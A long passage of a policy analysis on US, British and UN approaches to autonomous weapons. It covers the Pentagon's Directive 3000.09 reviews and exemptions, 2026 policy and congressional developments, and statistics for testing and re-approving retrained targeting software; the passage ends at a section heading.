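|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators what they need to exercise appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its procedures and its training allow them to do so |
| Time and area | The system will finish engagements within the limits commanders intend, or else stop or ask for input | No separate criterion |
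| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use take account of the risk to them | No separate criterion |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the system, and developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
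| Operators | No separate criterion | They have adequate training and a display they can readily understand |
| AI ethics | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first review mostly covers a design and plans, because little else exists yet, while the second covers evidence. The criteria on time, area and bystanders oddly appear only in the first list, even though a drone might pass the first review and then leave its assigned area during testing. Officials at the second review could still object, because the directive's general policy requires every covered weapon to stay within the limits its commanders intend, but they would have to do so under the broad heading of performance.

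The two reviews do not cover every step in staged autonomy. Developers would normally demonstrate a function before the first review, and crews could try the weapon in exercises before the second. Limited fielding requires the second approval, but wider operation requires no further senior review as long as the weapon and its intended use stay within what the officials approved. The directive does not list an increase in the number of weapons among the changes that require a new review, so a service with approval to field 20 patrol drones might later field 2,000 without seeking approval again.

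### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

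Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review, and the service has to document twice why the exemption applies. Phalanx and Patriot fit the defensive exemption. It covers only "materiel" targets, so a gun that selected and fired at soldiers climbing a fence would need the senior review. But an aircraft is materiel even when it has a pilot, and the exemption covers the job that Patriot batteries were doing when they shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

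The exemption for defending unmanned systems is new. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) exempted only the defence of manned platforms and installations. The new exemption is also looser than the one for crewed ships, because it does not require a time-critical or saturation attack. The justification for automatic defence is weaker as well, since sailors may die if a gun on a crewed destroyer does not fire, whereas a gun on an unmanned boat protects only the boat. A navy could still argue that its supervisor is watching, and that unmanned boats would be useless if they were lost to cheap attacks.

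The lost-link rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned systems appears in the 2012 edition but not in the 2023 edition. A drone designed to pick new targets when its link failed would probably now count as autonomous and lose its exemption, so the result may be much the same. But developers now have to infer from a definition what used to be an explicit design rule.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review at the request of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the under secretary for policy, acquisition or research. The directive does not define urgency or set a time limit for a waiver. The 2012 edition said that a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 edition dropped that sentence, but a separate paragraph and other Pentagon directives still require a legal review.

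The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The weapon could have been in use for weeks by then, but the notices create a list of waivers, which makes it harder for waivers granted for urgency to become routine without anyone in Congress noticing.

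### Has any weapon been through the review?

Very little about this is public. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons have gone through the review. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 defence act requires the secretary to report to the defence committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of such weapons.

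Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon or forced a redesign. Few weapons may have been submitted, most may be exempt, or the results may be classified. Supporters and critics of the directive have both had to argue mainly from its text, which does not show how often the review is used.

### Flexible words and gradual upgrades

The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" undefined in "appropriate levels of human judgment". A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service (CRS) quotes, says that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. CRS adds that human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

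A decent argument for leaving the word open is that any fixed rule strict enough to stop version 3 of the patrol drones in an open valley might also stop a ship from defending itself. But without a fixed rule, officials have no threshold below which they must refuse. Two sets of officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both be following the directive.

The directive's other standards are also flexible. The 2012 edition said that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The 2023 edition replaces this with "sufficient confidence", which is more realistic because no test can guarantee how a weapon will work, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The glossary adds that minimising failures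 does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Upgrades are the main difficulty for staged autonomy, and the directive addresses them. A semi-autonomous weapon that becomes autonomous through modification needs both reviews, as a new autonomous weapon would. An already approved autonomous weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those officials approved.

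The rules clearly cover the step from version 1 of the patrol drones to version 2, because the software starts firing without an operator's approval. It is less clear whether they cover the step from version 2 to version 3, because reduced supervision is not on the list of changes that trigger a new review. Removing the veto might count as a substantial change to the algorithms, or the officials might have made the veto a condition of their approval. If neither is true, the army could argue that it is still using the weapon the officials approved, against the same launchers in the same valley.

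A weapon can also remain semi-autonomous while its operator does less and less. Suppose the first release of a program outlines possible launchers on the operator's screen. The second ranks them, and the third preselects the most likely one for the operator to confirm. The fourth presents five vehicles as a group, which the operator approves with a single confirmation. The directive allows semi-autonomous weapons to identify targets, prioritise selected ones and decide when to fire, provided that an operator decides which targets to engage. The operator still formally makes that decision in the fourth release, though it may amount to pressing a button.

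None of these four releases would reach the senior officials if the service that owned the weapon kept classing it as semi-autonomous. The directive tells commanders not to modify or use exempt weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions, but to obey, they have to recognise which release took the weapon outside them. For autonomous weapons, the directive gives a fixed point of comparison, since the test is how far the current version differs from the approved one, not from last month's. An exempt weapon has no senior-approved version to compare it with.

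Developers can also increase autonomy outside the directive, because it does not cover unarmed platforms. Over several years, they could teach an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft to search for, detect and follow vehicles without any senior review. The review would apply only when someone added a weapon and the ability to select targets. By then, the service's years of experience with the aircraft would make that last step seem minor. That experience would be useful evidence about the sensor, but it would not include any decisions about whom to attack.

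Software that recommends targets to a headquarters is usually outside the directive too, since it is not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets. This would cover the recommendation that reaches a commander, which may well influence a strike more than the missile's guidance does. It could also add a great deal of ordinary command software to the workload of the three officials who review weapons. A narrower rule for software that nominates targets seems more practical.

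### January to June 2026

The directive is Pentagon policy, not law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Several decisions in 2026 put pressure on it.

In a January memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts and to avoid models whose makers restricted lawful military uses. He also set up a board that could waive internal requirements not based on statute. How far this weakened existing requirements is open to dispute. The memo did not cancel Directive 3000.09, and in March the Congressional Research Service still described the directive as current policy, including its link to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. But the directive's senior review is an internal requirement not based on statute, so its supporters had reason to worry that the board could waive it, even if the board never did so for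 a weapon.

The contract terms led to a break with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful uses to make of a product. Talks failed at the end of February 2026. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and by 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

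The Pentagon had a reasonable point about democratic authority, since voters do not choose the executives of AI companies. But no American policy bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" can include them. Once the contract limit is gone, the remaining safeguards are the law of war, which applies to every weapon, and Directive 3000.09, which the government was about to order the Pentagon to rewrite.

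That order came on 5 June in a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, which told the secretary to update the directive within 90 days. The White House wanted the update to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The sentence ordering the update does not mention human judgment, which is a different requirement from respect for the chain of command. Version 3 of the patrol drones could respect the chain of command because a commander with the proper authority would have switched them on.

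NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the new policy, and any exception can last a year at most, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Contracts must also bar suppliers from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people saw the termination rule as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Commanders have some reason not to want a supplier switching off software during a battle. But the same rules discourage a company from limiting what its model does in a weapon, even when the company knows the model's faults better than the buyer does.

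### Objections in Congress

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth to object that the 90-day deadline, together with the aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", raised doubts about whether anyone had properly analysed the risks (Gallego, 2026). Weaker safeguards could cause friendly fire and kill civilians in countries that host American forces.

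Gallego also argued that such an incident could harm American military interests, because a host country might restrict bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause an incident deliberately, by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this possibility, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on fielding such weapons, had staff responsible for limiting civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June.

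The letter does not show that 90 days was too short. Officials had worked with the directive for more than a decade, and a rewrite could tighten it. Just Security argued in July that the definitions needed an update but not an overhaul. Gallego still has a good answer to the claim that safeguards only slow a force down, since losing the use of an allied airfield would slow it much more.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. It would also spell out what human judgment requires: a system would have to let human operators supervise it and intervene or stop it, include fail-safe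 mechanisms for manual control, and send its controllers adequate monitoring data. The draft would also require record-keeping and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These requirements would go further than the directive, which treats supervision as a feature of only some autonomous weapons. Taken literally, they would be hard to reconcile with a radar-hunting drone that its crew cannot contact after launch, or with version 3 of the patrol drones, whose operator learns nothing about individual attacks. The committee probably did not mean to ban such weapons outright, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Pentagon lawyers might argue that supervising a mission before launch, or being able to recall a whole flight, is enough.

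The text largely followed a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The Pentagon can currently remove the review by editing its own directive, but it could not do so if the text became law. The law would not provide the staff to carry out the tests, however. The draft requires the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt, in a year when the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

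### What had become of the rewrite and the bill by December

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No rewritten directive seems to have appeared in public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new text without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The 2024 defence act requires the secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public. Unless the Pentagon has replaced it, the 2023 edition still applies.

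Hegseth sped up approvals for counter-drone weapons in a memo he signed on 28 September, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo gives each approval step a responsible owner and a deadline. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can grant interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable.

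The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is sensible for a base under attack by drones, where people can die because of a slow approval. It applies less well to weapons that search for targets, because a delay usually means keeping an older weapon for longer. The memo does not change the rules for using counter-drone weapons in operations, and many of those weapons would fall under the directive's defensive exemption anyway.

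The House and Senate also still had to agree on a joint text of the defence bill and pass it when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) came out on 17 November. In early December, support in the bill for the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. No final act seems to have been passed by then, so it was still unclear whether the Senate's rules on human judgment would remain after negotiations with the House.

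If they do not, their supporters will soon be better placed to try again. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). He could then put much the same text into the next bill, although a president who opposed the text could veto it.

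### British policy

In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, a set of internal rules on dependable AI in defence. The rules apply to the ministry's AI in general, including planning and logistics software as well as weapons. They put into practice five ethical principles from 2022, on human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, the reduction of bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life.

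This breadth lets the British rules cover systems that the American procedure misses, such as software that recommends targets to a commander but isn't considered a weapon, and reconnaissance drones that haven't been armed. Because the duty continues through a system's life, a team also has less scope to treat a software release as outside its responsibility. The American directive has the advantage of a definite approval step, in which three named offices must approve a particular weapon before it can proceed, whereas a general duty to manage risk is easier to meet with paperwork.

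British policy also does not specify how much human control is enough. The government says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons, and it opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Depending on what counts as the context, the phrase could allow both a ship's automatic gun and version 3 of the patrol drones, or only the gun.

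### The UN talks and the November 2026 conference

The UN talks use a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines "judgment", which the United States prefers, with "control", which campaigners prefer, and "context-appropriate" lets each government argue that its own weapons qualify. Government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the review conference in November 2026, but not on its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference then had to decide what to do with those elements.

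A clear majority of states initially backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the plan was weakened. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and the new rules were mainly supposed to "clarify" or "codify" existing law. On Friday, a proposal for a "framework protocol" appeared, which few seemed to understand. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the text contained neither, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

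Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and the tone of the article reflects this. Other reports support its main points, however. *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, cites reports by The Guardian and the Associated Press that Russia drew out the talks, the United States opposed binding rules, and more than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were prepared to accept one, even though autonomy is valuable to it in the war it is fighting.

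The argument over "codify" was about substance as well as wording. An instrument that only codified existing law would satisfy those who want human control as a way of obeying that law, but not those who want it as an additional rule. A state could then field version 3 of the patrol drones if it judged each use lawful, with no separate duty to keep a person able to stop a shot. An additional rule could impose that duty even if the state was confident in its software.

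Officials disagreed about the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations the month before. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty remains possible, because the expert group may recommend by the end of its two-year mandate that the instrument become a binding protocol. But any recommendation will again need consensus, so the states that resisted binding rules in November will be able to block them again.

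The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict all others. American policy has no such prohibition. A weapon that selected human beings as targets would fall outside the exemption for defensive systems and would need approval from the three officials, which they could grant. They would have to see evidence about failures and risks to bystanders, but the directive does not require them to refuse because the target is a person.

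States that want binding rules could also negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and those treaties changed what many armies buy. The United States and Russia joined neither. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. A treaty on autonomous weapons could set a firm standard of human control for the states that joined it, but the Pentagon's reviewers would still decide whether a US drone could choose its own targets.

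## Test evidence, software updates and renewed review

American reviewers need "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as intended, and most of that confidence has to come from tests. Suppose the army wants to move the patrol drones in the river valley from version 1, in which an operator approves every shot, to version 3, which attacks suspected rocket launchers without approval. Version 1 has fired 200 missiles without hitting a lorry. This is good evidence about the drones and their operators working together, but weak evidence about version 3, because the operators may have rejected dozens of lorries that the software had flagged. Reviewers need a count of every target the software recommended, including those the operators rejected.

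### Five ways to test the drones

| Method | What testers do | What they can learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the software many times in a computer model of the valley | How it copes with rare combinations, such as fog and a convoy together | Anything the modellers got wrong or left out |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Feed simulated signals to the drone's real computer | Whether late or damaged messages cause faults | Real scenes and weather |
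| Range trial | Fly the drone against stand-in vehicles on a test range | Whether the sensors, software and missile work together | Ordinary traffic, and an enemy who reacts |
| Operational test | Have ordinary crews use it against an opposing team with decoys, camouflage and jammers | How crew and drone cope when someone tries to defeat them | Tricks the opposing team did not think of |
| Shadow running | Let the software recommend targets on live patrols while a person makes every decision | How often it is wrong in real traffic | What happens after the software's own shots |

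Only simulation can cheaply supply tens of thousands of cases, so its accuracy matters a great deal. Pentagon rules require the intended user or another suitable agency to validate and accredit any simulation that supports a purchasing decision, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). Testers can check a simulation by staging the same 50 encounters on the range and in the model. If the software flags lorries on the range that it ignored in the simulation, thousands of clean simulated runs lose most of their value as evidence.

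Shadow running is the test closest to real use. During version 1 patrols, the army could record which vehicles version 3 would have attacked. If 990 ordinary vehicles cross the valley in a morning, three mornings would test version 3 on nearly 3,000 vehicles it should not attack.

If operators in shadow running see a recommendation before they decide, automation bias will lead some of them to agree with it, and the software will look better than it is. The army could hide the recommendations at first, then show them in a later round to learn how crews use them. Operators also make mistakes, so analysts should check a sample of vehicles against other evidence, including vehicles that neither the operator nor the software flagged. Shadow running cannot show how the software performs after its own first shot, when smoke covers the road and the other drivers are turning round.

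### How many clean trials are enough?

Statisticians have a simple rule for tests that produce no failures. Let p be the true chance of a wrong engagement in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

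If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 such trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

A trial counts toward the 299 only if the software could have made the mistake being tested. For wrong engagements by version 3, one trial is one encounter with a vehicle that is not a launcher. A flight over an empty valley does not count, and neither does an encounter with a real launcher, which tests whether the software misses targets.

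A system that gets through 299 encounters without an error could still do serious harm. Its error rate could be just under 1%, which would mean nearly ten wrongly flagged vehicles in a morning, more than the eight missiles the four drones carry between them. To expect fewer than one such error per patrol, the army would need an error rate of about 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 error-free trials to show. To expect fewer than one error in ten patrols, it would need about 30,000.

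A single error raises the number of trials needed to support the 1% claim from 299 to 473. Developers may prefer to correct the fault and start a new series, which is legitimate if the correction works. But if the true error rate is 1% and the corrections achieve nothing, each series of 299 trials has a 5% chance of being error-free, and the chance of at least one error-free series in ten is about 40%. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the failed series too.

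### Why 300 trials may be worth only ten

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose testers drive ten lorries past a drone 30 times each on one sunny afternoon. If the software gets a lorry right on the first pass, it will probably get the same lorry right on the other 29, so the 300 results provide much less information than 300 independent trials would.

A standard approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of passes per lorry and ρ is the correlation between passes by the same lorry. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 77 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 4%. With a correlation of 1, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26%. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a series without failures, because every result is the same. They have to design the trials to keep it low, by varying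 the vehicles, weather, backgrounds and viewing angles.

The mix of vehicles in the tests matters as well. Suppose that a tenth of the vehicles in the valley are lorries carrying pipes, and that the software mistakes 20% of these for launchers but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 2%. But if only five of the 299 test encounters involved pipe lorries, there is a one-in-three chance that the software would identify all five correctly and the testers would report an error rate below 1%.

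A test result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. After a heavy snowfall, or once farmers start driving harvesters along the road, the drones may see things that the tests didn't cover. Suppose 5% of the traffic is now of an untested kind. The error rate for those vehicles could be as high as 100%, so the upper bound for the whole valley rises from 1% to about 6% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%).

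Enemy troops are harder to test for than snow because they look for the software's weaknesses and exploit them as often as they can. If they learn that the drones ignore launchers under a certain kind of tarpaulin, they will soon cover most of their launchers with it. They might also fit frames to civilian lorries to make them look like launchers, so that the drones waste missiles on them. An opposing team in an operational test should therefore be free to study earlier runs and change its tactics, because even a hundred successful runs against one repeated tactic are poor evidence of how the drones will handle a new one.

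The Department of Defense accepts that no finite amount of testing is guaranteed to reveal every outcome. A chart in its guide shows how far testers can verify different kinds of system, and lists the most advanced kind of autonomy as "TBD".

### Frozen, retrained and learning models

Training sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how a model responds to an image. In a frozen model, the weights stay the same after testing, so the test results still apply if the army uses the drones in similar conditions against a similar enemy. An approval can become outdated only if something outside the model changes.

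Developers retrain a model by adjusting its weights between releases, usually with new examples. An engineer can often change one rule in a conventional program without affecting the others, but retraining can change a model's response to every image. A release that corrects the mistake about pipe lorries may therefore start flagging buses. Strictly speaking, the 3,000 clean trials tested only the old release. If the developers issued a new release every month, the army would have to run about 100 trials a day to repeat those tests each time.

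Developers therefore need a defensible way to carry some test evidence over from one release to the next. Version control records the exact code, weights, training data and settings in each release, so testers know what they tested and a crew can return to an earlier release. In regression tests, testers run the new release on cases that the old one handled correctly, to check whether it still does. They can replay thousands of recorded encounters in an afternoon. But developers who see the same cases repeatedly will start to tune the model to them, so testers should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

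The Pentagon guide advises programme offices to assess upgrades, design changes and reused parts for safety within the whole system. It notes that a module's earlier record does not make it safe in a different system, and cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, which ended after about 40 seconds. Engineers had reused a software module from Ariane 4 that was needed only on the launch pad. During the flight, the module tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The navigation unit then sent diagnostic data to the flight computer, which swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

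A third kind of model changes its own weights while in use. According to the guide, any learning after validation invalidates that validation. It recommends that operators should be able to switch learning off, and that newly learned behaviour should not affect safety functions until someone has validated it. The drone can still record what it would have learned, so that developers can test the changes after the mission. This amounts to retraining between releases, which is much easier to supervise than learning during use. It also keeps the same model on all four of the brigade's drones. If each drone learned on its own, their models could soon differ, and tests of one would be a poor predictor of how the others behave.

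However, the department does not rule out learning during a mission. Under its guide, the decision depends on whether the likely benefit outweighs the risk of using unvalidated decision logic. Such learning is compatible with the precept on validation only if it cannot affect safety. For example, a drone might be allowed to learn to save fuel in a crosswind, but not to recognise a new kind of launcher.

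### Limits that do not depend on the model

Some safeguards can stay in place when the model changes. The guide recommends limits on how long an autonomous function may run, where it may run and how it may move the vehicle. If an operator cannot supervise a function, engineers can add a "deterministic checkpoint", a simple fixed program that checks the complex software's planned actions and blocks any that break a rule. The patrol drones' checkpoint might block any shot outside the valley, after 10:00 or within 300 metres of a village. Engineers can test these few rules thoroughly and run them on a separate processor, so they do not need to repeat this work whenever they retrain the classifier.

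But such a checkpoint cannot determine whether a vehicle inside the limits is a launcher. The guide also suggests rejecting predictions that fall outside the model's confidence limits and referring them to a person. This helps when the software's confidence is low, but not when it misidentifies a pipe lorry with high confidence.

The guide also proposes that an operator's selection of a vehicle should expire after a time that suits the mission, which would limit how long a drone could act on it after losing its radio link. If the selection expired after two minutes, a school bus could still stop beside the vehicle within that time, but the drone could not act on a selection made half an hour earlier.

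The department also recommends "flexible autonomy", which lets people switch autonomous functions on and off without reprogramming the system. This suits staged autonomy because a commander who loses confidence in a function can withdraw it the same day. But developers have to assess every combination of functions that a crew could choose, and ten functions that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations.

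All these precepts are recommendations. A programme office can depart from them if it documents its reasons and the responsible authority accepts the added risk. The guide also acknowledges that forces have hurried many prototypes into the field because troops found them useful, even though they lacked an effective safety programme.

### When does an update make a new weapon?

Legal review is separate from the senior policy review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway, and each military service has a department that does this, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*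 (2020).

A reviewer first checks whether any treaty or customary rule bans or restricts the weapon. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) describes the next step as comparing the weapon's normal or expected use with the rules on the lawful use of weapons. For version 3, the lawyers would need test data for that step, because they cannot judge whether the drones can distinguish launchers from lorries without an error rate for the traffic expected in the valley. If the weapon fails the review, they can list corrections that would allow it to pass a later one.

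These reviews usually come late in the purchasing process, when lawyers have less chance to influence the design. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) proposes starting them in the early design stages. Software also raises a problem after the purchase, because a review at the end of development cannot examine later releases.

Article 36 does not define "new", and nobody has settled how much an update must change before the duty to review applies again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes the strict position that a state should review a system again if an update, retraining or learning in the field changes how it behaves, because the state's forces are no longer using the system that the lawyers reviewed. The logic is sound, since the lawyers based their conclusion on how the weapon behaved.

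Almost every retraining changes behaviour a little, so under a strict rule a force with many systems and monthly releases would overload its lawyers with reviews, most of them about trivial changes. Review would also delay releases that make a weapon safer. If the developers have corrected the mistake about pipe lorries, each week of legal review is another week in which the drones may attack these lorries. A force could respond to the rule by updating less often, which would keep faulty software in use.

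The European Union's AI Act offers a compromise, though it does not apply to military systems. It allows the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning to define permitted changes in advance, and assessors examine them at the start. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes this as an allowed "update envelope" with expected shifts in performance.

A military lawyer could do something similar. The original review of the patrol drones might permit retraining as long as the target types, kind of terrain and operator's role stay the same, and the false alarm rate on a secret set of test cases stays below 0.1%. Any release outside those limits would go back to the lawyers. This seems better than reviewing every update, but only if testers compare each release with the version the lawyers reviewed. If they compared it only with the previous release and tolerated an error rate 10% higher each time,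 the rate could reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases.

American purchasing policy sets no threshold for retraining AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the existing rules to an imagined programme for targeting software and found explicit provisions on software versions and long-term support. A memorandum from the White House budget office also requires agencies to monitor AI after buying it, but gives neither a baseline for recognising that the incoming data have changed nor a threshold for retraining, so a programme office would have to choose its own.

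### The counter-drone memo of September 2026

The Pentagon met the same problem when it tried to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) reports that Hegseth's memo of 28 September bars repeat safety reviews only where the system, its configuration and its use are all the same, and still allows them if a material change brings new risk.

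If "configuration" includes the software version, every update creates a new configuration, which a service remains free to review. If it refers only to the equipment, an automatic gun with a retrained classifier might keep its old approval. The exception for material changes is also somewhat circular, because testers often can't tell whether a change has created a new risk until they do the review. Quick regression tests on every release would help, with a full review whenever the results differed by more than a set amount.

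The memo makes a good case for faster reviews, because drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and bases have fewer defenses while they wait for paperwork. A spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's work against small drones, said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The 10-day target for legal reviews excludes time lawyers spend waiting for information. ExecutiveGov reported that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, avoid extensive review.

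Reusing approvals can also improve the evidence. The memo requires officials to use test results and clearances from other services and agencies, and the task force will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments. If four services each run 100 trials without a failure, each can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3%, but by pooling their results they can claim that it is below about 0.75%.

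That calculation works only if the services tested the same version in similar conditions. Results for a jammer on a desert range may be of little use at a base beside a busy airport. The memo also gives officials an incentive to approve doubtful requests. A refusal needs a signed explanation, which goes to the task force. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the defense secretary's office. Officials who delay a dangerous weapon for good reason will have to defend the delay, and some may find it easier to approve it.

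An incident in February 2026 shows what a quick approval can miss. US border officers used a Pentagon laser at Fort Bliss, near El Paso, against what they thought were drug cartels' drones but were actually metallic party balloons. Nobody had coordinated the firing with the Federal Aviation Administration, which soon afterwards closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*.

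The incident came months before the memo, so it is not evidence of the memo's effects. A second weapons safety review might not have prevented it either, because the mistakes were misidentifying the objects and failing to warn the aviation authorities. But it suggests that approval in one place should not replace checks on who else uses the airspace in another. *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats* (Singsit, 2026) reports that five federal departments agreed in November on a process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment. The process could reduce this risk if aviation officials have a real say in it.

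Interim approvals are the part of the memo closest to staged autonomy. They can carry conditions or a time limit, and they let crews use the system while others complete the long-term paperwork. They can allow limited fielding at a few sites for a narrow set of uses. They would be safer if each applied to a specific software version and ended on a fixed date, because a unit that has relied on a weapon for six months will be reluctant to give it up over missing documents.

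Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that the changes mostly concern who handles the legal work. The new copy removes references to a deputy general counsel for the programmes, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent reports no change to the 10-day target or the rule on material changes. The Pentagon's October summary of the memo gives no test for whether a retrained model counts as a material change.

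## What a human supervisor can and cannot do

Many of the safeguards described so far, including the approval step in version 1 of the patrol drones, depend on a person at a screen. That step protects a lorry driver in the river valley only if the operator notices that the vehicle is not a launcher and can still stop the shot.

### When approval can change the outcome

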